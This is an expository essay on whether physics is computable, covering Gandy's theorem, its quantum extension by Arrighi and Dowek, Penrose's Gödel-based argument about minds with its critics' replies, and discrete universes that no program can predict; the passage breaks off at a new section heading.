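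The Turing machine keeps the old pattern on one stretch of tape and writes the new one on another. It works through the cells one by one, looking up each cell's neighbourhood in the table. The order doesn't matter, because each new cell depends only on the old pattern. When the machine has finished, the new pattern becomes the old one and the process repeats.

There is no fixed limit on how many cells can change at once, but the number is finite at every step. A pattern in Life can spread by at most one cell in each direction per step, so one that starts inside a 3-by-3 square will fit inside a 2,003-by-2,003 square after a thousand steps. The Turing machine then has about four million cells to check at each step, which is slow but always possible.

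Gandy's proof also has to cover harder cases, including machines in which many processors print on the same part of a tape. Machines that build new parts add another difficulty. Suppose the Life grid is finite and adds cells at its edge as the pattern grows. Each edge cell needs three new cells beyond it, but two neighbouring edge cells share two of these. If each region produced its own new cells, the grid would contain duplicates.

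Gandy's treatment was very complicated. Sieg and Byrnes (1999), in *An abstract model for parallel computations*, gave a simpler version, and Wilfried Sieg later turned it into a short set of axioms, which Szabo explains. One operation determines what each small neighbourhood becomes. A second operation, on larger neighbourhoods, determines which of the new parts are the same part. Joining everything the small neighbourhoods have produced gives the next state. Sieg proved, without using Gandy's second principle, that a Turing machine can reproduce any system that satisfies the axioms.

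Thesis P is Gandy's claim that every "discrete deterministic mechanical device" satisfies all four principles. The mathematics does not prove it. Copeland and Shagrir accept the theorem but reject Thesis P, partly because of the relativistic machine, in which a computer performs infinitely many steps while an observer waits an hour.

### Why local causation matters most

Gandy called local causation "the most important of our principles". Arrighi and Dowek (2011), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, give an example that shows why. Each cell in a line is blank, 0 or 1. When a stretch of cells between two blanks consists of a 0 followed by *i* ones, the 0 becomes a 1 in a single step if the *i*th program halts, and otherwise stays the same. This system is discrete and each cell has only three states, but anyone who could set up such rows and watch them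 for one step could solve the halting problem. No finite table can contain this rule, because the first cell's next state depends on the length of the whole row, which has no upper limit.

Gandy also found that significantly weakening any of his principles, in almost any way, makes every function on the whole numbers calculable. He seems to have thought this result absurd, and therefore a reason to accept the principles. Copeland and Shagrir argue that there is nothing absurd about a more powerful device computing more functions. They are right that the result cannot show that nature obeys the principles, but it does show how much the principles rule out.

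Machines that obey Newton's laws need not satisfy local causation, because Newton's physics sets no upper limit on speed. Gandy pointed out that they could contain rigid rods of any length and messengers that travel arbitrarily fast. He said he was sorry about this, and left open the problem of finding a principle that would cover such machines.

Gandy also excluded analogue devices, which work with continuous quantities. He returned to them in a 1993 manuscript, *On the Impossibility of Using Analogue Machines to Calculate Non-Computable Functions*. He claimed that nobody could design an analogue machine to determine which of the first J programs halt without already knowing a limit on how long the halting programs take. Anyone who knew that limit could run all the programs on an ordinary computer for that long and see which had halted.

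One of his examples is a circuit that takes a computable current as input and outputs the current's rate of change. Mathematically, one can choose the input so that the output 1/2ʲ seconds after the start is above zero exactly when the *j*th program halts. But this pulse lasts only 1/2ⁿ⁺ʲ⁺¹ seconds, where *n* is the program's place on a list of all the programs that halt. If program 5 is in thousandth place, its pulse lasts less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ seconds. The designer would have to know *n* in advance to know how precise a clock to use.

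Gandy offered this as a challenge and did not think anyone could prove it in general. The physicist Tien Kieu replied that a quantum machine with a small chance of error might be an exception. Copeland and Shagrir consider the question open.

### Wolfram's thesis and the conditions it needs

In 1985, the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that universal computers "can simulate any physical system". This is a bolder version of the physical Church-Turing thesis than Gandy's, which covers only machines. Wolfram thought it held if every physical system has a finite density of information and can transmit information only at a finite rate, which are conditions close to Gandy's two physical assumptions.

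Discreteness and local causes are not quite enough to guarantee that a system is computable. In their restatement of Gandy's theorem, Arrighi and Dowek divide space into unit cubes and suppose that influences travel at most one unit in a fixed time T. A cube's next state then depends only on its own state and those of the 26 cubes around it. If each cube has two possible states, the table of rules has 2²⁷ lines, about 134 million. Arrighi and Dowek need five conditions to prove that the system is computable, and they describe what could go wrong without each one.

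| Condition | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The laws are the same everywhere | The *i*th cell flips only if the *i*th program halts |
| The laws are the same at all times | At the *i*th step, cells flip only if the *i*th program halts |
| A finite region has finitely many states | One cell holds any whole number and applies a non-computable function to it in one step |
| Influences have a top speed | A cell responds in one step to the length of a row of any length |
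| All but a finite region starts out blank, and the laws keep it so | The starting pattern already contains the answers to the halting problem |

The first, second and last examples satisfy both of Wolfram's conditions but are not computable. Most physicists would assume that the laws are the same everywhere and at all times, so this is more a gap in Wolfram's wording than a serious objection. Gandy's principles close the gap by requiring finite states and a single rule F that does not depend on the names of the parts.

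### What bare quantum theory allows

Gandy's theorem doesn't apply directly to quantum systems, since even one qubit has a continuum of possible states. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out in 1997 that the basic postulates of quantum theory do not restrict systems to computable behaviour.

In the textbook theory, one can define an observable, or measurable quantity, by assigning a real number to each of a set of perfectly distinguishable states. Suppose a system has one such state for every whole number *i*, and the observable assigns 1 to state *i* if the *i*th program halts and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who could measure this observable could find out whether the *i*th program halts by preparing state *i* and measuring it.

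The same trick works for the way a system changes over time. Add a qubit *b* to the system, let h(i) be 1 if the *i*th program halts and 0 if it doesn't, and consider the operation

|i, b⟩ → |i, b ⊕ h(i)⟩,

where ⊕ means that *b* flips if h(i) is 1 and stays the same if h(i) is 0. The operation only rearranges distinguishable states, and doing it twice puts everything back. It is therefore unitary, which is all that the postulates require of an isolated system. So either nature forbids some of the operations that the postulates allow, or the physical Church-Turing thesis is false.

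Arrighi and Dowek explain that Nielsen's argument and Deutsch's result that quantum computers compute nothing new are both correct, though they seem to conflict. Deutsch's result is about machines like his universal computer Q, while Nielsen's argument is about everything quantum theory permits. Nielsen's operation needs a system with infinitely many distinguishable states. If it covered only eight programs, it would be another finite table. But physicists can't simply ban infinite systems, because the standard description of a single particle moving along a line needs one. Nielsen called for restrictions that would make quantum theory computable without being invented for that purpose.

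### The quantum version of Gandy's theorem

Arrighi and Dowek's answer is to adapt the five conditions. Three stay essentially the same: the laws are uniform in space, they are uniform in time, and all but a finite region is blank. The rest of their assumptions are:

- The state space of a finite region is finite-dimensional, so a measurement of it has only finitely many possible results. A qubit qualifies.
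- The density matrix of any region after time T depends only on the density matrix, at the start, of that region and its surroundings to a distance of one unit.
- The amplitudes come from a restricted set of numbers, a "finite extension" of the fractions.
- The whole system changes by unitary operations.

These conditions rule out Nielsen's operation. A single cell can't store every whole number *i*, because it has only finitely many distinguishable states. The system could spread the digits of *i* along a row of cells, but then *b* would have to respond in one step to digits at any distance. Carrying out the operation gradually doesn't help either, because the theorem covers any number of local steps.

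A finite extension consists of the ordinary fractions, a few added numbers such as √2, and everything that arithmetic can make from them. With √2 alone, every number has the form a + b√2, where a and b are fractions. A program can store a and b and calculate without rounding. For example, (1 + √2)(3 − √2) is exactly 1 + 2√2. Numbers of this kind are enough to build a universal set of quantum operations.

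Unlike Gandy's theorem, the quantum theorem depends on this assumption. Gandy did not have to assume that the local rule was computable, because a table with finitely many entries, each chosen from finitely many options, always is. A quantum rule is also a finite table, but its entries are amplitudes, and a single amplitude can have infinitely many digits. Arrighi and Dowek accept that other sets of numbers might work, but say that the amplitudes must at least be computable, which rules out cases like the qubit whose frequency encodes the halting problem. The theorem is therefore no evidence that nature's constants are computable.

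The proof has to deal with entanglement. Suppose two qubits are equally likely to give 00 or 11 and never give 01 or 10. Each qubit on its own gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, just as it would if the two were random and unconnected. So knowing what happens to each region separately is not enough to work out what happens to the whole, although it was enough in Life.

Arrighi had already solved this problem with Vincent Nesme and Reinhard Werner. They give every cell a spare cell of the same kind. For each cell in turn, they run the whole system back one step, swap that cell with its spare, and run the system forward again. Influences reach only neighbouring cells, so everything further away is unchanged. The combined operation therefore acts only on a small neighbourhood and one spare cell, and it is the same everywhere. They proved that applying these operations and then swapping every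 cell with its spare reproduces a complete step of the system. A Turing machine can calculate each operation exactly, and it needs only finitely many because the rest of space is blank.

Arrighi and Dowek prove that, given the starting state of the whole system, a Turing machine can compute the system's exact state after any number of steps of length T. They assume ordinary flat space and leave systems that change continuously in time to later work. They also ask whether physicists could divide space into cells like this without making some directions different from others.

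The theorem fails if the basic laws can be random. Arrighi and Dowek imagine two cells containing 0, with *i* ones between them. In one step, each 0 turns into 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two results are correlated only if the *i*th program halts. Neither cell reveals anything on its own, so no signal has passed between them, but an experimenter could learn whether the program halts by repeating the trial and comparing the results. The theorem still applies to noisy systems, like those in Deutsch's argument, if the noise comes from surroundings that also meet the conditions, because one can treat the two together as one isolated system.

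### Discreteness is not enough

The word "suitably" in Deutsch's conjecture has to require more than discreteness. The row whose first cell responds to the halting problem is as discrete as the Game of Life, with only one more state per cell, but it is not computable. Life is computable because it is discrete and the same finite rule applies to every small neighbourhood. For a quantum system, the numbers in the rule must also be computable.

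A system can break these conditions and still be computable. Suppose the first cell of the row flips whenever the row has an even number of cells. That rule is just as non-local, but a program can predict the flip by counting the cells.

In 1993, Gandy applied similar reasoning to Penrose's suggestion that quasicrystals, solids whose atoms form an orderly pattern that never repeats, might grow according to non-local laws, and that brain structures might too. Gandy replied that if a mechanism obeying his four principles could reproduce each step of the growth, the whole sequence would be computable. He concluded that for Penrose's purposes "some kind of non-computability must be built into the theory", perhaps in how gravity makes quantum superpositions collapse.

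## Penrose's case: mathematical understanding is not computable, so physics is not

Penrose expects physicists to find a non-computable theory of the kind Gandy described, because he thinks mathematicians can do something that no program can. His evidence is a pair of theorems about proof, which the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Penrose (1996) recalls learning the details in a lecture course at Cambridge in the early 1950s. Before that, his view was probably close to "strong AI", which holds that having a mind is just running the right program.

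### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements, stated precisely enough that a program can check any proof. The standard system for the whole numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms cover addition, multiplication and induction. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every formal system corresponds to a program that prints its theorems one after another.

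Penrose mostly discusses statements of the form "this program never halts", which he calls P-sentences. No sound system can prove all the true ones, because we could then use it to solve the halting problem. We could run any program while searching the system's proofs for one showing that the program never halts, and eventually either the program would stop or we would find the proof.

Gödel also showed how to find a truth that a given system cannot prove. His own example was a statement about numbers, but the idea is easier to see with a program. For a system F, let C be a program that searches F's proofs for a proof that C never halts, and that halts if it finds one. Let G(F) be the statement that C never halts. If F proved G(F), C would find the proof and halt. F can prove the outcome of any finite run of a program, so it would also prove that C halts, and F would be inconsistent. So if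 F is consistent, it does not prove G(F). C then never finds a proof and never halts, so G(F) is true.

This is the core of the first incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent system with enough arithmetic has some statement it can neither prove nor disprove. By the second theorem, such a system cannot prove its own consistency. The reasoning about C proves the statement "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true", and F can reproduce that reasoning. If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G(F), which only an inconsistent F can do.

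Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, explains that PA cannot prove its own consistency, but second-order arithmetic, a stronger system, can prove that PA is consistent. Second-order arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency either, but third-order arithmetic can prove that second-order arithmetic is consistent, and the pattern continues up through set theory.

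### Lucas's argument of 1961

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, thought Gödel had shown that minds are not machines. His argument has three premises:

1. Any machine that someone proposes as a model of the mind is a physical version of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, F cannot prove G(F).
3. We can see that G(F) is true.

Lucas concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

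The problem is the third premise. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and a machine running F can prove this conditional too. To do better than the machine, we have to know that F is consistent.

We perhaps do know that some systems are consistent. In a commentary printed with Penrose (1990), the logician George Boolos granted that we know this of Peano arithmetic (PA), but not of ZF, the set theory in which mathematicians can express almost all of mathematics. He described how one set theorist, J, sent another, M, a supposed proof that a strengthened version of ZF was inconsistent. M found a mistake around page 39. Until then, Boolos says, M may have been confident that there was a mistake but did not know it. Gottlob Frege was confident in his own system in May 1902, and in June a letter from Bertrand Russell showed that it was contradictory. Boolos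 thought that nobody can rule out a million-page proof in ZF that 0 = 1.

Koellner's example is PA with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, added as an axiom. This system is consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true, and nobody knew whether it was when Koellner was writing in 2018. Any other unsolved P-sentence would work as an example. Someone who could tell whether any given system is consistent would be an oracle for P-sentences. Lucas cannot assume that people have this ability, because it already implies that they are not machines.

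### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more careful in a 1951 lecture, where he distinguished what is true in mathematics from what an idealized human mind could ever prove. By the first theorem, a sound system F always misses some truths. If the mind can prove that F is sound, it can also prove that F is consistent, which F itself cannot prove, so the mind can prove more than F. But Gödel saw that this leaves open the possibility of a sound system that proves exactly what the mind can prove and whose soundness the mind can never prove. In that case, some mathematical truths would be beyond human proof.

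He therefore concluded that at least one of two things is true:

- the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine"; or
- there are absolutely unsolvable problems about the whole-number solutions of equations, meaning problems that no humanly possible proof could settle.

Gödel believed the first and rejected the second, but did not think he could prove either view. He told the philosopher Hao Wang that a "clear proof that mind is not machine" might follow if someone resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth.

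Paul Benacerraf raised the third possibility against Lucas in 1967, that we might be machines that cannot identify their own program. Koellner shows that this is at least coherent, using a formal theory called EAT that combines the axioms of PA and rules for truth with generous assumptions about an idealized mind. The mind knows every truth of pure logic, draws every consequence of what it knows, knows only truths, and knows that it knows them. William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson had already worked out how three versions of the claim that the mind is a machine fit with these assumptions.

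| Claim about the idealized mind | Status in EAT |
|---|---|
| Some program proves exactly what the mind can prove | Consistent (Reinhardt) |
| The mind knows that some such program exists | Consistent (Carlson) |
| The mind knows of a particular program that it is the one | Contradictory (Reinhardt) |

Lucas's reasoning rules out only the claim in the last row, and a believer in mechanism needs only the first. Gödel's two-part conclusion, by contrast, is a theorem of EAT. This shows that anyone who wants to prove that the mind is not a machine has to assume something that EAT leaves out, but it is not evidence that the mind is a machine. The logician Martin Davis similarly held, according to *Martin Davis* (2025), that Gödel's theorem has "nothing decisive to contribute" to the question, although he thought the brain was a machine.

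### Penrose in 1989: mathematics does not rest on obscure rules

Penrose's extra assumption is about the nature of mathematics. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), which Penrose summarized the following year, he admitted that Lucas's argument was incomplete, because a mathematician has no means of knowing which system F to apply it to. His own version goes as follows:

1. Suppose that mathematicians judge what is true by following algorithms.
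2. A correct proof that convinces one mathematician will convince any other who understands it, so all their algorithms amount to one system, F.
3. If mathematicians knew that F was their system and trusted it, they would also accept G(F), which F cannot prove.
4. So F must be too complicated or obscure for anyone ever to know that it is valid.
5. But mathematicians do not bow to rules they can't understand. They accept a proof because they can reduce each step to something simple and obvious.
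6. So the supposition is false.

Penrose considered this as blatant a contradiction as one could hope for "short of an actual mathematical proof".

The fourth and fifth steps are consistent because they are about different rules. A proof on paper consists of simple steps, but F has to capture whatever goes on in a brain when someone finds a step obvious. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that F might be a simulation of a whole brain, which takes in a statement and eventually returns "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the brain itself. Every published proof could be clear even if nobody could ever survey the process that makes it seem clear. Boolos objected separately to the second step, arguing that when mathematicians quickly agree on a new theorem, their agreement shows that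 it follows from the mathematics they already accept, not that all of that mathematics is true.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose first argued for a weaker conclusion, that mathematicians do not use any algorithm they could know to be sound. He says none of the nine critics he was answering disputed this, and Chalmers explicitly agrees. The disagreement is over whether mathematicians might be using a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound.

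Penrose finds such an algorithm very far-fetched, partly because he cannot see how it could have evolved. It would have to handle questions that ZF cannot settle, and no such question ever affected whether our ancestors survived. He thinks natural selection favoured a general ability to understand, which happened to work for advanced mathematics too. That seems plausible, but it does not support his case, because a general ability can have uses far beyond those it evolved for whether or not it is computable.

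Penrose also considers a robot mathematician that engineers produce by letting networks learn or programs evolve. The finished program might be too complicated to understand, but the engineers would know the procedure that produced it, and Penrose argues that they could use this procedure to construct the corresponding formal system. Even so, they would not know that the system was sound. Gödel had already allowed for this when, according to Koellner, he told Wang that if a computer did match human mathematical intuition, either we would not know its exact specification or we would not know that it works correctly.

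People might also discover their own program, F, by studying brains. Chalmers sees no contradiction in that, because the discovery would depend on observation, and Gödel's theorem limits only what F can prove from its own resources.

### Mathematicians make mistakes

Alan Turing seems to have favoured a different reply, that people are fallible. Frege's system was inconsistent, for example, and Alfred Kempe published an incorrect proof of the four-colour theorem. If F sometimes proves falsehoods, it may be inconsistent, and then Gödel's theorems do not show that it misses anything.

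Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that his argument is about what they could in principle see to be true, given enough time and care. If their judgment were unsound even then, he says, mathematics would collapse, along with most of science.

Chalmers does not rely on human error either, although he defends the possibility of thinking machines. He points out that if human error were the only flaw in Penrose's argument, human arithmetic would include abilities that no sound system could have, and our unsoundness would somehow be essential to them. He considers this implausible. So it is reasonable to grant Penrose an ideal reasoner who makes no errors, although this makes it harder for Penrose to draw conclusions about real brains.

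### The new argument of 1994 and 1996

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a subtler argument that most critics other than Chalmers missed. It does not require anyone to inspect F or know which system they are. Penrose restated it in 1996, using "I am F" as shorthand for "F contains every method of proof that humans could in principle use".

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Then F is sound, because human methods of proof are sound.
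3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". On the supposition, this axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
4. So G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But I have just derived G(F′) from the supposition "I am F" by my own methods, which is exactly what F′ can do.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning works for any other system.

Chalmers blames the second step. He argues that a reasoner who is certain of being consistent runs into a contradiction whether or not the reasoner is a machine. Let B(S) mean "I believe S", and construct a sentence G that is equivalent to its own disbelief:

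G ↔ not B(G).

Suppose the reasoner believed G. A reasoner who notices its own beliefs would then believe B(G). Because G is equivalent to "not B(G)", it would also believe "not B(G)", so it would be inconsistent. The reasoner can work this out for itself. Since it is certain that it is consistent, it concludes that it does not believe G. But that conclusion is equivalent to G, so it now believes G and is inconsistent. No step in this derivation depends on the reasoner following a program. Chalmers concludes that we may well be sound but cannot know it beyond all doubt.

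Penrose answers that the contradiction arises only if the reasoner judges sentences of every kind. He imagines a reasoner that asserts every true P-sentence and nothing else. No program could do this, but such a reasoner could trust all its own assertions without contradiction. The sentence G, "I do not believe G", is not a P-sentence, so the reasoner never has to assert or deny it. Penrose says his argument needs soundness only for P-sentences.

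Penrose is right that trusting oneself need not be contradictory. The idealized mind in EAT knows that whatever it can prove is true, and Koellner avoids Chalmers's contradiction by defining provability so that nobody can construct the sentence G. But the mind in EAT could still be a machine, so trusting oneself is not enough to prove Penrose's conclusion. Penrose also has to reason about what would be true if he were F, and "I am F" is a statement about everything he can prove, not a P-sentence. The third and fifth steps of his argument rely on the truth of whatever follows from "I am F".

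Penrose's new argument requires notions of truth and provability that apply to statements about truth and provability. Without restrictions, such notions lead to paradoxes like "this sentence is not true". Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, finds that Penrose seems to use unrestricted notions of both, which would make his premises inconsistent. The usual restrictions either make his reasoning invalid or require further assumptions.

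Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tests the argument in the system DTK, where truth can apply to itself but paradoxical sentences count as neither true nor false. Gödel's two-part conclusion is provable in DTK, but Penrose's argument is invalid there. Koellner also proves that neither half of Gödel's conclusion is provable or refutable in DTK, even with stronger assumptions about what the idealized mind can prove. So a careful treatment of the paradoxes has not yet produced the proof Gödel hoped for.

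Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, defend two steps that Koellner rejects in Penrose's argument. Koellner objects that Penrose applies rules about truth and provability to sentences that may be neither true nor false. Corradini and Galvan reply that the steps are legitimate if one reads the sentences as statements about arithmetic, but they still call the argument partially inconclusive.

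### Can a system prove its own consistency after all?

*Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, November 2026) challenges Gödel's second theorem, or at least the usual reading of it. The paper presents a proof of PA's consistency that PA itself can formalize, and Artemov says that this proof dismantles the Lucas-Penrose argument.

Logicians can assign every possible proof a code number, and they normally express PA's consistency as a single statement, Con(PA), that no number is the code of a PA proof that 0 = 1. Artemov replaces this with an infinite list of statements: 0 is not the code of such a proof, 1 is not, 2 is not, and so on. Each is easy to prove in PA by checking the number. Artemov adds a program *s* and one finite proof in PA that, for every number *x*, *s*(*x*) is a PA proof of the statement about *x*.

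The program examines the proof with code *x* and finds how complicated its formulas are. PA can define truth for all formulas up to any fixed level of complexity. *s* then uses the definition for the right level to show that the axioms in the proof are true and that each step preserves truth, so the last line cannot be 0 = 1. PA has no single definition of truth for all levels, so the method does not produce a proof of Con(PA).

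Artemov argues that the list captures consistency better than Con(PA) does. PA's axioms do not rule out infinite "non-standard" numbers, and Con(PA) also covers these, even though none of them encodes a real proof. If the list is what consistency means, a machine that runs PA can prove its own consistency.

However, Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem and agrees that PA cannot prove Con(PA). Penrose needs only a P-sentence that people can see is true but the system cannot prove. Con(PA) still qualifies, because it is the claim that a program searching for a contradiction in PA never halts. For the ordinary numbers, that claim is true exactly if PA is consistent. Anyone who sees that PA is consistent therefore sees something that PA cannot prove.

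It is also unclear how much an internal proof of this kind is worth, because Artemov describes a trick program that meets the same formal requirement. If *x* is the code of a proof that 0 = 1, the program proves the item from that contradiction, since anything follows from a contradiction. Otherwise, it proves the item by direct calculation. The trick would work even for a system with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. Artemov rules it out because it does not correspond to a genuine argument for consistency. He acknowledges that this is an informal judgement, but answers that Gödel's approach also depends on one, about which formula really expresses consistency. That is fair, but it does not help against Penrose, who thinks machines cannot make such judgements. The objections from Boolos and Chalmers do more damage to Penrose's argument.

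### From minds to physics

Suppose Penrose is right about mathematicians. He then reasons roughly as follows:

1. No program can match human mathematical understanding.
2. Understanding makes a difference to what mathematicians say and write.
3. Understanding is something the brain does, and the brain is a physical object.
4. If every physical process in the brain were computable, a program could simulate the brain and produce the same mathematics.
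5. So some physical process in the brain is not computable.

Gödel would have rejected the third premise. He thought the brain was "to all appearances" a finite machine, so if the mind surpasses every machine, its work cannot be reduced to the brain's. Penrose instead holds that the mind is physical and concludes that physics is not computable. He also disagrees with John Searle, who accepts that a computer could simulate a brain but denies that the simulation would understand anything. Penrose objects that a physical law can be mathematically precise without being computable.

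The second premise has observable consequences. Penrose expects that sensitive enough questioning will eventually expose a computer, because he thinks it does not really understand. The questioning would have to be open-ended, since a program could store the answers to a fixed list. In 1996 he wrote that he did not believe a computer could converse as fluently and intelligently as the robot in his book appears to. Chatbots now routinely do, so he was wrong about fluency, but his claim about understanding is harder to test.

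The step from minds to physics has a more serious weakness, because the first premise is about an ideal mathematician and the third is about real brains. As Koellner notes, the idealized mind knows logical truths that have more symbols than the observable universe has fundamental particles. No brain knows such truths, so real mathematicians might be entirely computable even if the ideal they aim for is not. Penrose grants that this may "seem not unreasonable", but he asks how a computable creature could recognize such an ideal and get closer to it.

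Yet computers do something similar. A computer that runs every program for longer and longer finds more and more of the programs that halt, and never lists one that doesn't. Its list approaches the full list of halting programs, which is not computable. So approaching a non-computable ideal does not require non-computable physics. Penrose would have to show that mathematicians do better than any program could. The theorems they have proved so far cannot show this, since some program could prove the same ones.

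Penrose thinks physicists could learn that nature is non-computable from a well-tested theory with that property. He does not expect a direct experiment to reveal whether physics is computable. In the same way, physicists called the classical world deterministic because Newton's theory is deterministic and had passed other tests. Deutsch says much the same about testing his principle.

### Why chaos, chance and present quantum theory are not enough

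Penrose needs a process that no program can simulate and that a brain could use to reach correct conclusions. He rules out chaotic systems, in which tiny initial differences grow into large ones, because he regards them as computable in principle. In practice they behave as if they had a random ingredient, but he doesn't think a brain could use randomness to achieve anything non-computable. That fits the result that machines which toss coins with computable probabilities can compute only what Turing machines can.

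Penrose distinguishes two processes in quantum theory. Between measurements, a system's amplitudes change smoothly and deterministically, according to the Schrödinger equation. When someone measures the system, one of the possible results occurs. Penrose accepts that Deutsch's quantum computer, which makes full use of the first process, computes nothing that a Turing machine cannot. In the standard theory, the second process is pure chance. So neither process gives him a way to explain how mathematical understanding could be non-computable.

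Penrose thinks the two processes do not really fit together and that physicists need a new theory to unite them. In his proposal, objective reduction, gravity makes superpositions collapse spontaneously. Non-computability would enter mainly through which of the superposed alternatives results from the collapse, and less through when the collapse happens. Results that now look random would therefore have to follow a non-computable rule. By his reasoning, the rule would also have to go beyond what oracle machines can do, because Gödel's argument applies to them too.

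Other physicists have proposed similar theories of collapse in which the selection is random. Penrose sees no basic incompatibility between those theories and his own, and he admits that his physical reasons for expecting a non-computable rule are "far from conclusive". His main reason is the argument about mathematicians.

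## The case for leaving the question open: discrete does not mean computable

Gandy concluded that discrete machines are computable, and Penrose concluded that brains are not. Copeland and colleagues think that neither proved his case. They treat both theses as empirical hypotheses that only physics can settle, and they think it has not yet settled either.

Gandy claimed he could prove his thesis from very general assumptions about parts and causes. Copeland and colleagues reply that some discrete, deterministic machines fall outside those assumptions, and that whether such machines are physically possible is a question only physics can settle. They think it "a pity" that Penrose relied on Gödel's theorem, because doing so draws attention away from what they see as an ordinary scientific hypothesis about the brain. They say the hypothesis might be true even without new physics, since no program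 can answer every question that arises within present quantum theory, such as whether a material has a "spectral gap" between its lowest energy and the next. They also note that Turing suggested in a 1951 radio lecture that quantum mechanics might prevent a computer from simulating a brain. They advise keeping "an open mind" about Penrose's thesis. In *Physical Uncomputability*, Copeland (2017) adds that the computability of physics remains open even if the universe is finite.

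The question can remain open even if one answer is more likely. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson sees no theoretical or empirical reason to expect physics to solve problems that Turing machines cannot. Over centuries, physicists have discovered only laws that a computer can simulate, given the starting conditions. One could object that physicists test laws by calculating their predictions, so they would be slow to find a law that resists calculation. Even so, the record Aaronson cites is a good reason to bet on computable laws. It does not show that a discrete, deterministic world must have them, and some imaginary worlds of this kind do not.

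### Penrose's polyomino universe

In his foreword to *A Computable Universe*, Penrose (2012) grants that a discrete universe is "much more in harmony with current ideas of computation" than a continuous one. But he had already invented two discrete universes that no program can predict.

The earlier one comes from *The Emperor's New Mind*. The state of this universe at any moment is just a pair of whole numbers, (m, n). klen, in the forum post *computability in classical physics*, summarizes the rule:

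- if program number m halts, the next state is (m + 1, n);
- if it never halts, the next state is (n + 1, m).

Suppose that program 1 halts and program 2 does not. The universe moves from (1, 0) to (2, 0), and then to (1, 2). If it starts at (0, 0), every number eventually comes first in the pair. A complete record of its history would therefore show whether each program from number 1 onwards halts, so no program can produce that record.

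The toy universe in Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* uses a puzzle about shapes instead of the halting problem. A polyomino is a shape made of equal squares joined edge to edge, like a domino or a Tetris piece. A set of polyominoes tiles the plane if unlimited copies of them, turned or flipped as necessary, can cover it without gaps or overlaps. Each state of the universe is a finite set of polyominoes, and what happens next depends on whether that set can tile the plane. To adapt the earlier rule, one could number all the finite sets and let a state be a pair of them. If the first set tiles the plane, the next set on the list replaces it. If it doesn't, the two sets swap places, and the one that was second is replaced by the next on the list.

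A program can often work out whether a set of tiles can cover the plane, which makes tiling look easier than the halting problem. If the set cannot tile the plane, it fails to cover some square region, and a program that tries larger and larger squares will eventually reach that region. If the tiles can form a block that repeats for ever, a program can find the block. But both searches go on for ever if the set tiles the plane only in patterns that never repeat. Penrose announced one such set in 1994, according to Wolfram Science's *Polyominoes*.

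Robert Berger proved in 1966 that no program can determine, for every finite set of tiles, whether copies of them can cover the plane. He used square tiles with coloured edges, where touching edges must match. The tiles can be designed so that each row represents a Turing machine's tape at one step, and the row above it represents the tape at the next step. No tile fits above a machine that has halted, so the tiles can cover the plane if and only if the machine never halts. (The hard part of the proof is forcing every tiling to contain the start of the computation.) A program that could always answer the tiling question would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Solomon Golomb then extended the result to polyominoes by replacing the colours with bumps and dents. *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids and other combinatorial* (2020) reports that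 the question is undecidable even for sets of only five polyominoes.

No single program can make the right prediction for every state of such a universe, but some states are easy to predict. If the set of tiles is a single square, anyone can see that it tiles the plane. Prospect's *Fearful symmetry* (2013) describes Penrose telling an audience that the rules are well defined but never let anyone predict what will happen, which is slightly too strong.

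Gandy's theorem implies that a universe like this must violate at least one of his four principles. It violates local causation. Its states meet the other three, since each state determines the next and a fixed number of levels of nesting is enough to build any finite set of polyominoes from one kind of square. But whether a set tiles the plane depends on all its shapes together, with no limit on their number or size, and changing one square of one shape can change the answer. Penrose's rule supplies that answer in a single step, even though the infinite plane is not part of the universe. If the universe had to lay out the tiles itself, a few at each step, a program could simulate every step, but the universe might never reach an answer.

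Like Arrighi and Dowek's row of cells, the example shows that an exact, discrete law need not be computable, though the example is not meant as a theory of nature. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (Calude, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) makes the same point about determinism in general, which does not require either the laws or the starting conditions to be computable.

Calude and colleagues also examine Penrose's other reason for wanting non-computable laws. In *The Emperor's New Mind* he worried that if the laws were deterministic and computable, people could calculate what they were about to do and then do something else. Calude and colleagues reply that computable laws do not make this possible. Suppose a universal computer could predict the output of every program, including its own, before the program finished. Take the fastest program that produces a particular output on that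 computer. The predicting program would have to produce the same output even faster, which is a contradiction. So people could fail to predict their own actions in time even if every law were computable.

Copeland and Shagrir give a discrete example of their own, in which the non-computability comes from timing. Two simple machines write on a shared tape. One prints only 1s and the other only 0s, and each moves on to the next blank square. If the timing of their steps is computable, a program can work out what will be on the tape. But suppose that, as a brute fact about this universe, the gaps between their steps are such that the tape contains 1, then a 0 if program 1 halts, then 1, then a 0 if program 2 halts, and so on. No program can print this sequence. Copeland and Shagrir see no reasonable grounds for denying that such a universe is discrete and deterministic. They are right, but this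 example is less impressive than Penrose's, because the answers to infinitely many halting questions are built into the timing.

### A computer with endless time

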